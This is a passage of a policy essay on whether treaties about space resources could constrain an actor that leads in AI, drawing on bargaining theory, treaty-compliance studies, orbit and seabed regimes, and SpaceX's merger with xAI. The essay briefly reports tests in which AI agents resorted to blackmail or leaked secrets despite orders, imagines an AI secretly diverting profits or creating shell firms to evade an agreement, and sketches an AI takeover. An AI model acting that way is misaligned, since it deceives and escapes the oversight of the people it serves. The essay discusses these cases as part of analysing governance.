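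*Treaty-Following AI* raises the same problem for promises to share the benefits of AI, since a country that was far behind could do little if the leader broke its promise. In *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier post, O'Keefe cites as a warning Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia later broke.

The commitment problem most weakens the promise of shares, because the leader would hand them over only after it has won. It matters less for a rule that other governments can enforce immediately, though such a rule also weakens as q falls.

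### What could make the promise credible

Better verification is one reply. Forethought notes that factories and power stations are visible and take time to build, so governments could monitor them more easily than AI software. The United States and China might each pledge to limit how much new power generation they build each year. Each could stop cooperating if the other cheated, so both would have a reason to keep complying.

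This works only while the victim of cheating can recover. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is shot never gets another turn. If collectors double every eight months, a state that cheats undetected for a year becomes 2.8 times as large as it would have been, which its rivals might survive. If they double every month, it becomes about 4,100 times as large. So the faster collectors grow, the more frequent inspections have to be. Inspections also only reveal that someone has broken a promise, so the commitment problem remains if nobody can respond.

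AI might help to solve the problem it has made worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines two countries that verifiably restrict their automated armies so that they can't violate a treaty, or an independent AI that enforces an agreement between them. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe lists space colonisation among the subjects on which parties might want to make promises before AGI and keep them afterwards. The post sketches terms for two companies that agree to share the profits of AGI:

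- Both companies build all their advanced AI agents to obey the law, and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding.
- A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, checks the agents and how their developers trained them.
- If the agreement is ambiguous, the reading that constrains the agents more applies.
- Neither company may use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both have equal access to it.

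Without such terms, one company's AI might create a second system that secretly earned money and sent it directly to the shareholders, so the other company could never claim its share. An AI could similarly evade an agreement on space by setting up a new firm, not bound by the agreement, to own the collectors. O'Keefe accepts that the terms would probably leave loopholes.

This is the most promising reply in principle, because it limits what the leader can do after it has won. It is also the most demanding, because the leader must be unable to retrain or replace its AI systems, and its rivals must be able to confirm this before they fall behind. Today's systems are not reliable enough for this. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to. A commitment that nobody could undo would also preserve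 any mistakes in it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise.

To avoid such mistakes, Forethought recommends explicitly temporary agreements. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim terms and opened talks on permanent ones after five years. This helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date is dangerous in a promise to share space, because if the agreement expires after the AI race is over, the winner renegotiates it from a far stronger position.

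Parties could instead transfer resources in stages, so that no one has to promise as much. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rivals have no reason to attack it. When European powers acquired territory, they sometimes did this by letting their rivals make matching gains. In space, a leader could give its rivals working collectors as it built them.

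The stages would have to be short. If the number of collectors doubles every eight months, those built in the latest year make up 65% of the total, and those built in the latest month 8%. If the leader owes its rivals 40% of what it builds, about a quarter of all collectors are at risk just before each yearly transfer, compared with about 3% if transfers are monthly. If the number of collectors doubles every month, 20% are at risk even with monthly transfers.

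In Powell's model, each concession makes the state that receives it stronger, but the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. This peace does not protect the weaker state's share, because the stronger state makes one demand after another, each just small enough that its rival would rather give way than fight. Staged transfers protect a follower only if they go from the leader to the follower and give the follower something it can defend.

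The last reply is that the leader may not value having everything much more than having a large share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guarantee of 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Suppose a race would give the leader an 80% chance of winning everything and its rival a 20% chance. If value rises with the square root of the share, the leader would rather have a guaranteed share above 64% than race, and the rival would rather have one above 4%. Both therefore gain from any division that gives the leader between 64% and 96%. If value rose in proportion to the share, only an 80:20 division would leave neither worse off, unless racing itself caused losses that a deal would avoid.

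Diminishing returns also make a promise easier to keep after the race is over. Even 60% of the Sun's output is about 13 trillion times the energy people now produce. In the example of the grab, a 20% chance of effective intervention is nearly enough to deter the leader if each doubling of its share adds the same value.

But this reasoning applies better to a leader that wants wealth than to one that wants power over others. Suppose the leader cares only about dominating everyone else, which requires 90% of the Sun's output. An agreement that gives it 60% is worthless to it, so it will attempt a grab whenever it has any chance of success. Diminishing returns also don't solve the commitment problem if q is exactly zero, since the leader still slightly prefers 95% to 60%. But they do make it easier for a small motive, such as a scruple or a wish for a good reputation, to keep the leader to the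 agreement.

### Which holders of power a rule could restrain

How well each mechanism works depends on who holds the AI power.

| Holder of AI power | Joint intervention | Promised shares | Legitimacy | Existing rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with its own goals | Only before it can defeat everyone | Only while it is unsure of winning | No | Hardly |
| A small group with obedient AI | Only before it can defeat everyone | Only if something binds it beforehand | Only if its AI obeys the law | Hardly |
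| One dominant state | Hardly | Only if something binds it beforehand | Yes, while it needs its people or its AI obeys the law | Within a narrow range |
| Several rivals | Yes | Yes, if power shifts slowly or commitments are credible | Yes | Yes |

These mechanisms can work between unequal rivals. In the example of the grab, a leader with a 58% chance of defeating any intervention should still keep to the agreement. The weaker parties only need to be able to do enough damage in time.

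A single dominant state is harder to restrain from outside, but it may have internal divisions. Its legislature could require law-following AI in the army and civil service while no party knew who would control them, because each party would fear that the others might misuse them. A small group planning to seize power would instead want AI that would break the law for it. The group might have such systems built secretly or remove the legal limits from existing ones. Law-following AI could restrain the group only if people outside it had controlled how developers built the systems and could still prevent changes.

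An AI that had taken power for its own purposes would be the least likely to respect a rule about space. Forethought imagines a comparatively mild takeover in which an AI cares somewhat about people, leaves them a flourishing society on Earth, and controls the resources outside the Solar System. Even then, the AI's values, rather than a treaty dividing up space, would protect people on Earth.

According to the conditional form of the downstream claim, a dominant actor ignores rules. This is mostly right about rules enforced through intervention by others, since nobody can threaten an actor that has no equals. But a state could dominate the world and still depend on soldiers, engineers or machines that would not break a treaty. If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably obey the law, and governments adopt them before anyone becomes dominant, a space rule could bind even a dominant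 actor.

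## The record of powerful states under resource rules

Bargaining theory explains why a strong state might obey a rule. The historical record can show whether strong states have obeyed such rules, but rarely why. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether international rules change what powerful states do or only reflect what those states already wanted.

### The dispute over institutions

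John Mearsheimer (1994) concluded in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, so a treaty about asteroids would count.

Mearsheimer belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some ability to attack others, and that none can be certain what the others intend. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and plan rationally for it. Mearsheimer argues that states therefore fear one another and try to gain power relative to their rivals. A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because a rival would benefit more. On this view, the strongest states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of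 power. Mearsheimer sees NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and argues that the balance of power between the two blocs, rather than the alliance itself, kept the peace in Europe.

If this is right, the downstream claim follows almost immediately. Anyone who knew the distribution of AI power could predict both the rules for space and who would get the resources, and knowing the rules would not improve the prediction about resources.

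Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that institutions make a difference "in conjunction with power realities". They agree that states are self-interested and that no higher authority can enforce agreements. But they argue that states with the same power and interests will behave differently depending on whether an institution exists. An institution can supply information, make negotiation easier, make promises more credible, and pick out one of several possible deals as the obvious one. They concede that institutions would not matter between two states whose interests were perfectly opposed and who had no one else to deal with.

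Keohane and Martin also ask why governments put so much money and reputation into institutions that supposedly have no effect. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might break up without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and admitted three more countries, and NATO was preparing to expand. These developments count against his forecasts, but they don't prove that either institution changed what its strongest members did.

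Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers found that rules about the kinds of tanks a ship may use sharply reduced deliberate discharges of oil at sea. Compliance depended on the type of rule. Inspectors can see what equipment a ship has, which suggests that rules about visible hardware in space would work better than rules about intentions.

*The Outsiders*, an essay by the political scientist Stacie Goddard, takes a middle position. It argues that membership of international institutions did not restrain China and Russia, and even helped them win allies and gain leverage over trading partners, but did shape the strategies they chose. If the same applied in space, membership would change how a rising power tried to take the asteroids, but would not stop it from trying.

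### Rules that states would have followed anyway

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, but they tend to sign treaties they expect to follow. Their compliance is therefore weaker evidence for the independent-lever view than it appears.

Counting treaty violations is uninformative unless one knows how difficult the treaties are to comply with. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in her own district than in one with full funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires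 states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Treaties that require states to change more need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country would respond to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So if a powerful state obeys a rule that requires it to give up almost nothing, that is very weak evidence that it would obey one that required it to give up 40% of the Sun's output.

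Researchers have tried to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons countries join it. The best-known debate is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Some of that difference of 50 percentage points may reflect which countries chose to accept the article rather than the treaty's effect.

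But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before they signed, going from 70% to 31%. The IMF generally urged countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

In an earlier study, Beth Simmons had adjusted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and still found that signing the treaty made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to adjust for unmeasured motives, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The method estimates three equations together: which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which non-signatories do. If countries that sign despite measured characteristics that make signing unlikely also impose fewer restrictions than those characteristics would suggest,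 a hidden motive probably explains both. Von Stein found this pattern among signatories, and the treaty's estimated effect fell to about 13 percentage points. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may join because it intends to comply, and then comply in hard times because it has joined. They also found that most of the fall from 27 to 13 points came from a change Von Stein had made to how the model accounted for the time since a country's last restriction, not from hidden motives. With that change alone, Simmons's original model gave 12.4 points.

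They then tried matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They could match 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The paired countries had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and were alike on most other measures. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 4 to 43). This comparison deals well with the fall in restrictions before signing, since both countries in a pair had the same record. But it assumes that they have no unmeasured differences. Yonatan Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, argues that all earlier methods had significant limitations, and proposes estimating states' preferences with a spatial model, which places states on a scale according to those preferences.

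The exchange makes it likely that Article VIII changed some behaviour, though the effect may be much smaller than in the raw figures. It is weaker evidence about great powers and space, because the average signatory was a middling economy that wanted investors' trust, which a state that leads the world in AI might not need.

There are too few rules about unowned resources for statistics of this kind. A rougher test is to predict each outcome from the distribution of power alone, and then see what is left for the rule to explain.

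### Satellite slots and the Bogotá Declaration

A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot. This geostationary orbit is valuable for broadcasting and communications, but satellites that use the same frequencies interfere if they are too close together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates their positions and frequencies.

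On 3 December 1976, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed the Bogotá Declaration, claiming sovereignty over the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory (First Meeting of Equatorial Countries, 1976). Brazil signed as an observer. Under the declaration, keeping a satellite there required permission from the country below, and satellites already in place had no right to stay. The signatories argued that the orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity and is therefore not part of outer space, so the ban on appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty didn't apply. This argument is poor because the Moon's orbit also depends on Earth's gravity.

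Their political complaint was stronger. They wrote that the industrialised countries had carried out a "technological partition of the orbit" in the name of non-appropriation, and that this was appropriation in practice. Some people similarly fear that an AI leader will take the asteroids without ever claiming them.

If power alone decided who got the orbit, countries with rockets would have ignored the Declaration, filled the orbit as they pleased and left nothing for anyone else. They did dismiss the Declaration. SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of the law on solar power satellites, reports that the space powers vigorously rejected the Declaration's claims. The lawyer Gerry Oberst (2002), in *Equitable Access To Space*, recalls that it "was not taken seriously" even when ITU conferences had to debate it. In 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Japan and 13 other countries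 still told the ITU that such claims "cannot be recognized".

But part of the orbit was reserved for countries regardless of who arrived first. In 1977 an ITU conference reserved broadcasting positions for every country in Europe, Africa, Asia and much of the Pacific, generally with room for five analogue channels each. A conference in 1983 did the same for the Americas. The World Administrative Radio Conference (1988) carried out a 1979 resolution to "guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access" to the orbit by giving every member an allotment for satellite links between fixed ground stations.

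The idea of equitable access did not originate with the Bogotá signatories. Their Declaration cites a provision on it from the ITU's 1973 convention, and the 1977 conference opened only weeks after they met. According to the ITU, growing congestion made its members take equitable access more seriously, and they set aside capacity especially for countries that could not yet use it.

These plans cover only certain frequency bands. In most other bands, a newcomer must avoid interfering with whoever filed first. Because the orbit, the countries and the balance of power are the same in both cases, this is the closest the record comes to an experiment in which only the rules vary. Foggia and Mendas, in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, describe the planned bands as the only ones available for national satellite projects, and report that many countries have turned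 their allotments into working assignments. If they are right, the rules changed which countries got these resources.

Foggia and Mendas work for Eutelsat, a commercial operator that uses this spectrum, so they have an interest in the matter. A version of the selection problem also applies here, because the space powers helped decide which bands to reserve and left themselves plenty of others. And weak countries had some leverage, since nearby transmissions on the same frequencies interfere with even a strong country's satellites. The owner of an asteroid mine wouldn't depend on others' restraint in this way.

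The reserved shares have also eroded. The ITU (2023) publishes a protection margin for each country's broadcasting positions, in decibels. A margin above zero means that calculated interference is within the plan's limit. The worst-case margin for Uganda, one of the Bogotá signatories, fell from 3.6 decibels in 2000 to −22.3 in 2023, which means that calculated interference rose from less than half the limit to about 170 times the limit. The main cause was the growing use of "implicit agreement", under which a country that doesn't object in time to a new satellite system counts as having accepted it. Wealth alone doesn't explain which countries lost protection, since Belgium's worst-case margin fell to −19.4 while Mali's stayed above zero. But the procedure favours countries with enough staff to read every filing.

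In 2019 the ITU's members agreed to let countries with badly degraded positions apply for new ones. Of 55 eligible countries, 45 applied, and 41 had new assignments in the ITU's lists by 2023. So power explains why the Declaration failed and probably why the reserved shares are modest, but those shares exist because of the rule, which also led the ITU to replace many of them after they had lost their value.

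### The Moon Agreement

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979, and it came into force in 1984. Article 11 makes the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". The agreement's parties must set up an international regime to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible, and one of its purposes is to share the benefits equitably. The agreement also covers the other bodies of the Solar System, so it would apply to the company in the opening example if its government had joined.

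Based on the distribution of power alone, one would expect countries able to reach the Moon to refuse to share what they found there, and the record of the Moon Agreement fits that expectation. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never ratified it, and France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left 17 parties. None of them could mine the Moon alone, so compliance has required little of them so far.

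The case also bears on a hopeful argument from 80,000 Hours, which suggests that governments may be unusually generous about matters that will become important only in the distant future. Because they care little about gains so far away, they can use such issues to signal goodwill. In 1979 lunar mining was at least decades off, and the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote. But the generosity ended when governments had to bind themselves, so the distance of the gains apparently made them more willing to approve a principle but not to ratify it. 80,000 Hours itself doubts that governments show this generosity in practice.

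Saudi Arabia's departure is the only sign that the Moon Agreement constrained anybody. It gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, about six months after signing the Artemis Accords, which are far more permissive about mining. A government that thought the agreement meaningless would have had little reason to leave. But leaving was easy, so the constraint can't have been strong. The rule does not help explain the behavior of the major space powers.

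### Mining laws and the Artemis Accords

Between 1969 and 1972 the United States landed six crews on the Moon, and no other country could have removed them or followed them there. Despite this complete but temporary lead, the United States complied with the principle of non-appropriation and claimed no territory. Congress passed a law in 1969 declaring that the American flag on the Moon was a symbol of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty.

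The United States claimed no territory on the Moon after landing there in 1969, but it had no use for lunar land. It had also agreed not to claim any in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, before either superpower could be certain of landing first. Each gave up a claim it might not have been able to make in return for the other doing the same. The episode supports the idea that rivals can agree while the winner is unknown, but it didn't test whether the winner would keep a promise that required giving up something valuable.

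Giving up mining could be expensive, and the capable states have interpreted the principle against national appropriation to suit themselves. In November 2015 the United States adopted the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles American citizens to own and sell any space resources they obtain. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In October 2020 (80,000 Hours incorrectly gives 2022), the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for civil space exploration. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

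Power alone predicts this well, because states that can act will read a vague rule in the way that lets them. Their reading has also spread. About 60 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by early 2026, although China and Russia had not and plan their own lunar research station. The Accords' sentence about extraction later appeared word for word among the disputed provisions of the UN working group's draft, so other states were negotiating over an interpretation that the capable states had written first.

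Yet Article II still seems to have shaped what they claimed. Congress disclaimed sovereignty over celestial bodies in the 2015 act and made the right to resources subject to the country's international obligations. A company owns what it has dug up but gets no title to the asteroid. This could affect who gets the resources, because under current American law a company with a year's head start can't register a thousand asteroids and exclude everyone else while its robots work through them. Congress might well have granted such titles if it had been free to, since governments on Earth often give miners exclusive rights to a site.

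This protection is weak, though. The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones" around operations, within which others should coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A company with machines on every promising asteroid could use these zones to keep competitors away without owning the asteroids. The equatorial states that signed the Bogotá Declaration in 1976 made a similar complaint about the geostationary orbit, arguing that technologically advanced countries were appropriating it by occupying it.

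The United States sought dozens of signatures for its legal interpretation, though it could have acted on it alone. Keohane and Martin would say this is because wide agreement makes a claim more secure and an arrangement easier to run. Mearsheimer would call the Accords a tool for competing with China. Both explanations fit, and both imply that the strongest space power still wanted something from weaker countries.

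### The deep seabed

The longest record of a rule about resources that nobody owns comes from the ocean floor beyond national waters, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and the United States voted in favour. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into a demanding set of rules, under which an International Seabed Authority would license mining, limit production and run its own mining enterprise. Private companies could have to sell their technology to that enterprise.

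If power alone decided the outcome, the countries with the technology would have rejected these terms or rewritten them, and they did both. The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, voted against the convention in 1982 and refused to sign it. Most other industrialised countries also stayed out. In July 1994, just before the convention came into force, governments adopted an agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan and Britain became parties within three years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

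This case strongly supports Mearsheimer's argument, but some of the original bargain survived. No state or company may own any part of the area. Companies still need a contract from the Authority, and applicants from richer countries generally have to offer a second site, or a stake in the venture, for the benefit of developing countries. The powerful states could have replaced the convention with an agreement among themselves, but they chose to accept some obligations in return for a title that everyone else would recognise.

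Even Lockheed Martin, an American company with exploration licences under American law, wanted that title. In 2013 its British subsidiary obtained a contract from the Authority, with Britain as its sponsor. Investors in a mine that will cost billions want to know that nobody will dispute the ownership of the metal. But no country's miners worked the seabed commercially in those decades, because the work was difficult and metal prices were often low, so the rule can't be credited with keeping American miners away.

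In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The firm already held exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining. The Authority's secretary-general and China objected that mining under American permits would breach international law. In January 2026 NOAA, the American agency that handles the applications, merged its procedures for exploration and mining, and the company filed a new, larger application.

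Power explains only part of this. The United States was not much stronger in 2025 than it had been in 2013, and the convention had not changed, but a new administration was more worried about China's control of critical minerals and less interested in international approval. An analysis that treats the United States as a single holder of power would miss this. Similarly, how a state that leads in AI treats space rules could depend on who governs it when expansion begins.

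The convention may still have some influence, because its parties have a duty not to recognise titles to seabed minerals acquired outside the regime. The Metals Company has relied on Allseas, a firm based in Switzerland, for its ship and collecting machinery, and has tested processing with a partner in Japan. Both countries are parties to the convention, so their governments have a legal reason to obstruct the project, though they may not be willing to use it against the United States.

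### A lead that none of these states had

The United States was the strongest state in all four cases, but it has never been close to the position that advanced AI might give someone. It produces about a quarter of the world's output, and other countries could hurt it through trade or, in Russia's case, destroy its cities. No state in the record had 90% of world output and machines that could disarm its rivals, so the record doesn't show how such a state would treat a rule it dislikes.

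The closest comparison may be the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, points out that American policymakers then pursued institutional aims as well as power. They supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification, often against the advice of realists. So a state with an extraordinary lead may want rules. But the American nuclear monopoly lasted only until 1949, and the United States needed allies to contain the Soviet army, which was in the middle of Europe.

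No one was yet mining the Moon, the asteroids or the deep seabed at a profit when governments wrote the rules for them. Only the geostationary orbit was already valuable, and there powerful states accepted a small restriction while keeping most of what they wanted. The record is therefore better evidence of how powerful states write rules than of how they behave when following them would cost a great deal of money.

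Speed is another difference. Countries took 12 years to revise the 1982 seabed regime into a form that most industrialised countries could accept. If solar collectors in space doubled every eight months, their number would grow about 260,000-fold in that time. A leader that could finish building while the other parties were still negotiating would not have to defy a treaty.

Where rules seemed to affect strong states, those states usually needed something from weaker ones: frequencies free of interference, recognition of a title, or ships and factories in other countries. A leader whose robots could mine, refine and build without foreign suppliers would need much less. This favours the conditional form of the downstream claim, since rivals with roughly equal AI would still need one another's restraint. It also suggests watching what a leader still depends on, because a space rule may stop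 constraining the leader when that dependence ends, even if every government still formally accepts it.

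## Companies that hold both AI and rockets

SpaceX launches most of what people put into orbit and, since February 2026, has also built advanced AI. It still needs the US government's permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, so it is a small test of how rules work on a company with both kinds of power.

### Who holds both

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its June share sale, SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI on 2 February 2026. The merger gave SpaceX the Grok family of large language models and a gigawatt-scale cluster of data centres around Memphis. After the share sale, Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of shareholders' votes, so he would largely control any lead SpaceX held.

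*Outsourcing the final frontier*, a Cambridge working paper by Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), calculates that SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to almost 80% in 2025. Its share of American launch mass was 94%. By July 2026, its broadband network, Starlink, had more than 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites in low Earth orbit, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026).

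SpaceX has no comparable lead in AI, and it rents computers to a stronger competitor. According to a passage from its prospectus, quoted in a reader's comment on cachecow's forum post *SpaceX S-1*, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Memphis data centres.

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial radio use in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX expects to start launching such satellites as early as 2028. Its application, quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), called the network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Such a civilization would use the whole energy output of its star, as the owners of a complete Dyson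 swarm could.

In March 2026 SpaceX announced a satellite with 100 kilowatts of power for its AI processors, according to SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026). A million of these would use 100 gigawatts, which is about 100 times the power of a gigawatt-scale cluster but only 0.6% of the energy humanity now produces. That would be a very small step toward using the Sun's whole output, which would take another 52 doublings.

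Google has some of the world's best AI but no rockets of its own. In November 2025 it announced Project Suncatcher, which is developing satellites that carry AI chips. At the time, it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet, a satellite company. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns the rocket company Blue Origin, which applied in March 2026 to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) cites a list of nine companies with such plans, five of them American.

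In China, the state comes closest to holding both AI and rockets. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation had 93% of the Chinese launch market in 2025, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi. Private companies build much of China's best AI and some of its rockets. LaRivee and Petit report that the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, raised $83 million for one private rocket company, Orienspace. In May 2025, a state rocket launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites for ADA Space, a private company. No Chinese company combines AI and launch as SpaceX does, but the Chinese government has more power than the American government to make separate companies work together.

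### The licences they need

The United States carries out its Article VI duty to supervise companies in space mainly through two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, and the FCC licenses satellites' use of radio. Only governments can register satellite networks with the ITU, so SpaceX also relies on the United States for international recognition of its frequencies.

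Starmind's licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These intervals match the timetable that the ITU's members agreed in 2019 for large constellations, which probably shaped the American licence. The timetable is lenient, since SpaceX has 12 years to launch half of Starmind's satellites, whereas Amazon's 2020 licence for a broadband network allowed six.

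Even so, SpaceX would struggle to meet these deadlines with today's rockets. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing takes 250 launches. If each satellite has 100 kilowatts of computing, each launch would carry 40 satellites. Launching the 400,000 satellites due between the 2035 and 2038 deadlines would take about nine launches a day. In 2025 SpaceX launched about once every two days.

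The licence is stricter about radio. Starmind's satellites may use it only for backup and emergencies, and must stop transmitting if they cause harmful interference, as CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains. The satellites will mostly communicate by laser, which protects other operators but also makes the FCC less important to SpaceX, because neither the FCC nor the ITU allocates laser frequencies.

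Astronomers and environmental groups got less protection. The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and the American Astronomical Society answered that no other licensing agency could consider astronomy. The FCC also doesn't decide how much sunlight one company may collect. Starmind's best orbits follow the line between day and night, where solar panels are almost always in sunlight, and other companies want the same orbits. This is the nearest thing today to a contest over the Sun's energy. The FCC, which was set up to prevent radio interference, is handling it one application at a time and has so far approved only SpaceX's.

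### When regulators changed a plan, and when companies changed a rule

In 2020 SpaceX applied to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. In January 2026 the FCC raised its approval from 7,500 to 15,000 but put off a decision on the other 14,988, meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the FCC was weighing better broadband against crowded orbits and the need to coordinate frequencies. Ten months later it approved 67 times as many satellites for Starmind, at altitudes of up to 1,002 km, so the January decision looks like a delay rather than a firm limit on crowding.

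Amazon was due to have 1,616 broadband satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026 and was going to miss the deadline. Stan (2026), in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, reports that the FCC waived the deadline but in return took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028. SpaceX had opposed any extension. The decision changed Amazon's position against its competitors without changing its rockets or satellites, which is a small-scale example of what the independent-lever view predicts.

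SpaceX has also persuaded the FCC to relax its terms. In 2021 the agency let it lower the planned orbits of about 2,800 satellites from 1,100–1,300 km to about 550 km, although competitors warned of collisions and interference. In March 2025 the agency let SpaceX transmit at nine times the normal power limit, over the objections of AT&T and Verizon. Phenomenal World argues that SpaceX wins such disputes partly because it has much of the data that officials need to judge them.

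The first decision is weak evidence for that argument, because SpaceX had a good case. A dead satellite at 550 km falls back to Earth within years, while one at 1,200 km can stay up for centuries. The second is stronger evidence, since the FCC granted the waiver without fully resolving the technical objections and chose to monitor interference afterwards. Other changes helped the whole industry. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) abolished many licensing rules for all operators, but required them to share data on their satellites' locations.

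SpaceX has had more trouble with the FAA, which has proposed fines for alleged licence violations and delayed launches while SpaceX investigated accidents and made dozens of corrections. Officials can easily regulate a rocket before it launches, because they only have to withhold permission.

### The East India comparison

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the companies that European states chartered to trade with Asia, focusing on how a company gains power that its own government finds hard to take back. They identify four conditions that help: a monopoly, unclear law, rivalry between states, and a government that depends on the company. England's East India Company, chartered in 1600, had powers to make treaties, govern territory and wage war, which SpaceX does not have.

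Unlike the chartered companies, which got their monopolies from the state, SpaceX became dominant through the economics of reusable rockets. Reuse pays only if a company launches often, and there weren't enough customers for that. SpaceX created its own demand by building Starlink, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Launching often cut its costs and gave its engineers experience that competitors couldn't get. Marcuzzi and Terzi estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead.

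Some people expect unclear law to give companies that lead in both AI and rockets authority over others. For example, the Artemis Accords do not specify who decides how large a safety zone on the Moon should be or what happens if a competitor enters it. The first company to run a mine there will know more about the work than any government, so officials may adopt its practices.

Marcuzzi and Terzi think the American government is reluctant to intervene because restraining SpaceX could slow the country in its race with China. The government also relies on the company to carry astronauts and provide military communications. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the government off from the International Space Station. Neither carried out his threat. The quarrel is good evidence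 that each side could hurt the other, but not that SpaceX had more leverage.

Britain was slow to control the East India Company for similar reasons. A parliamentary investigation found the company guilty of bribery in 1693. When Parliament considered putting the company under the Crown, nearly a quarter of members held its stock, and the proposal failed. Parliament placed a government-appointed governor-general in India in 1773, ended the company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813, and took over its territories only in 1858. Terzi says "Space doesn't have that long" in the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the research, *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026).

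Many of the companies' property rules and legal precedents outlived the companies themselves, which is evidence against the washout of arrangements made early on a frontier. But those rules and precedents survived in places where people had built their lives around them, and nobody lives under rules about asteroids yet.

Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that any government will weaken its own champion during a race, so their proposals aim to make the government less dependent on it:

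- attach conditions on competition and data access to government contracts
- pay to keep other launch companies in business
- put a government representative on the board
- buy a minority stake
- get the Artemis countries to support an alternative launcher together

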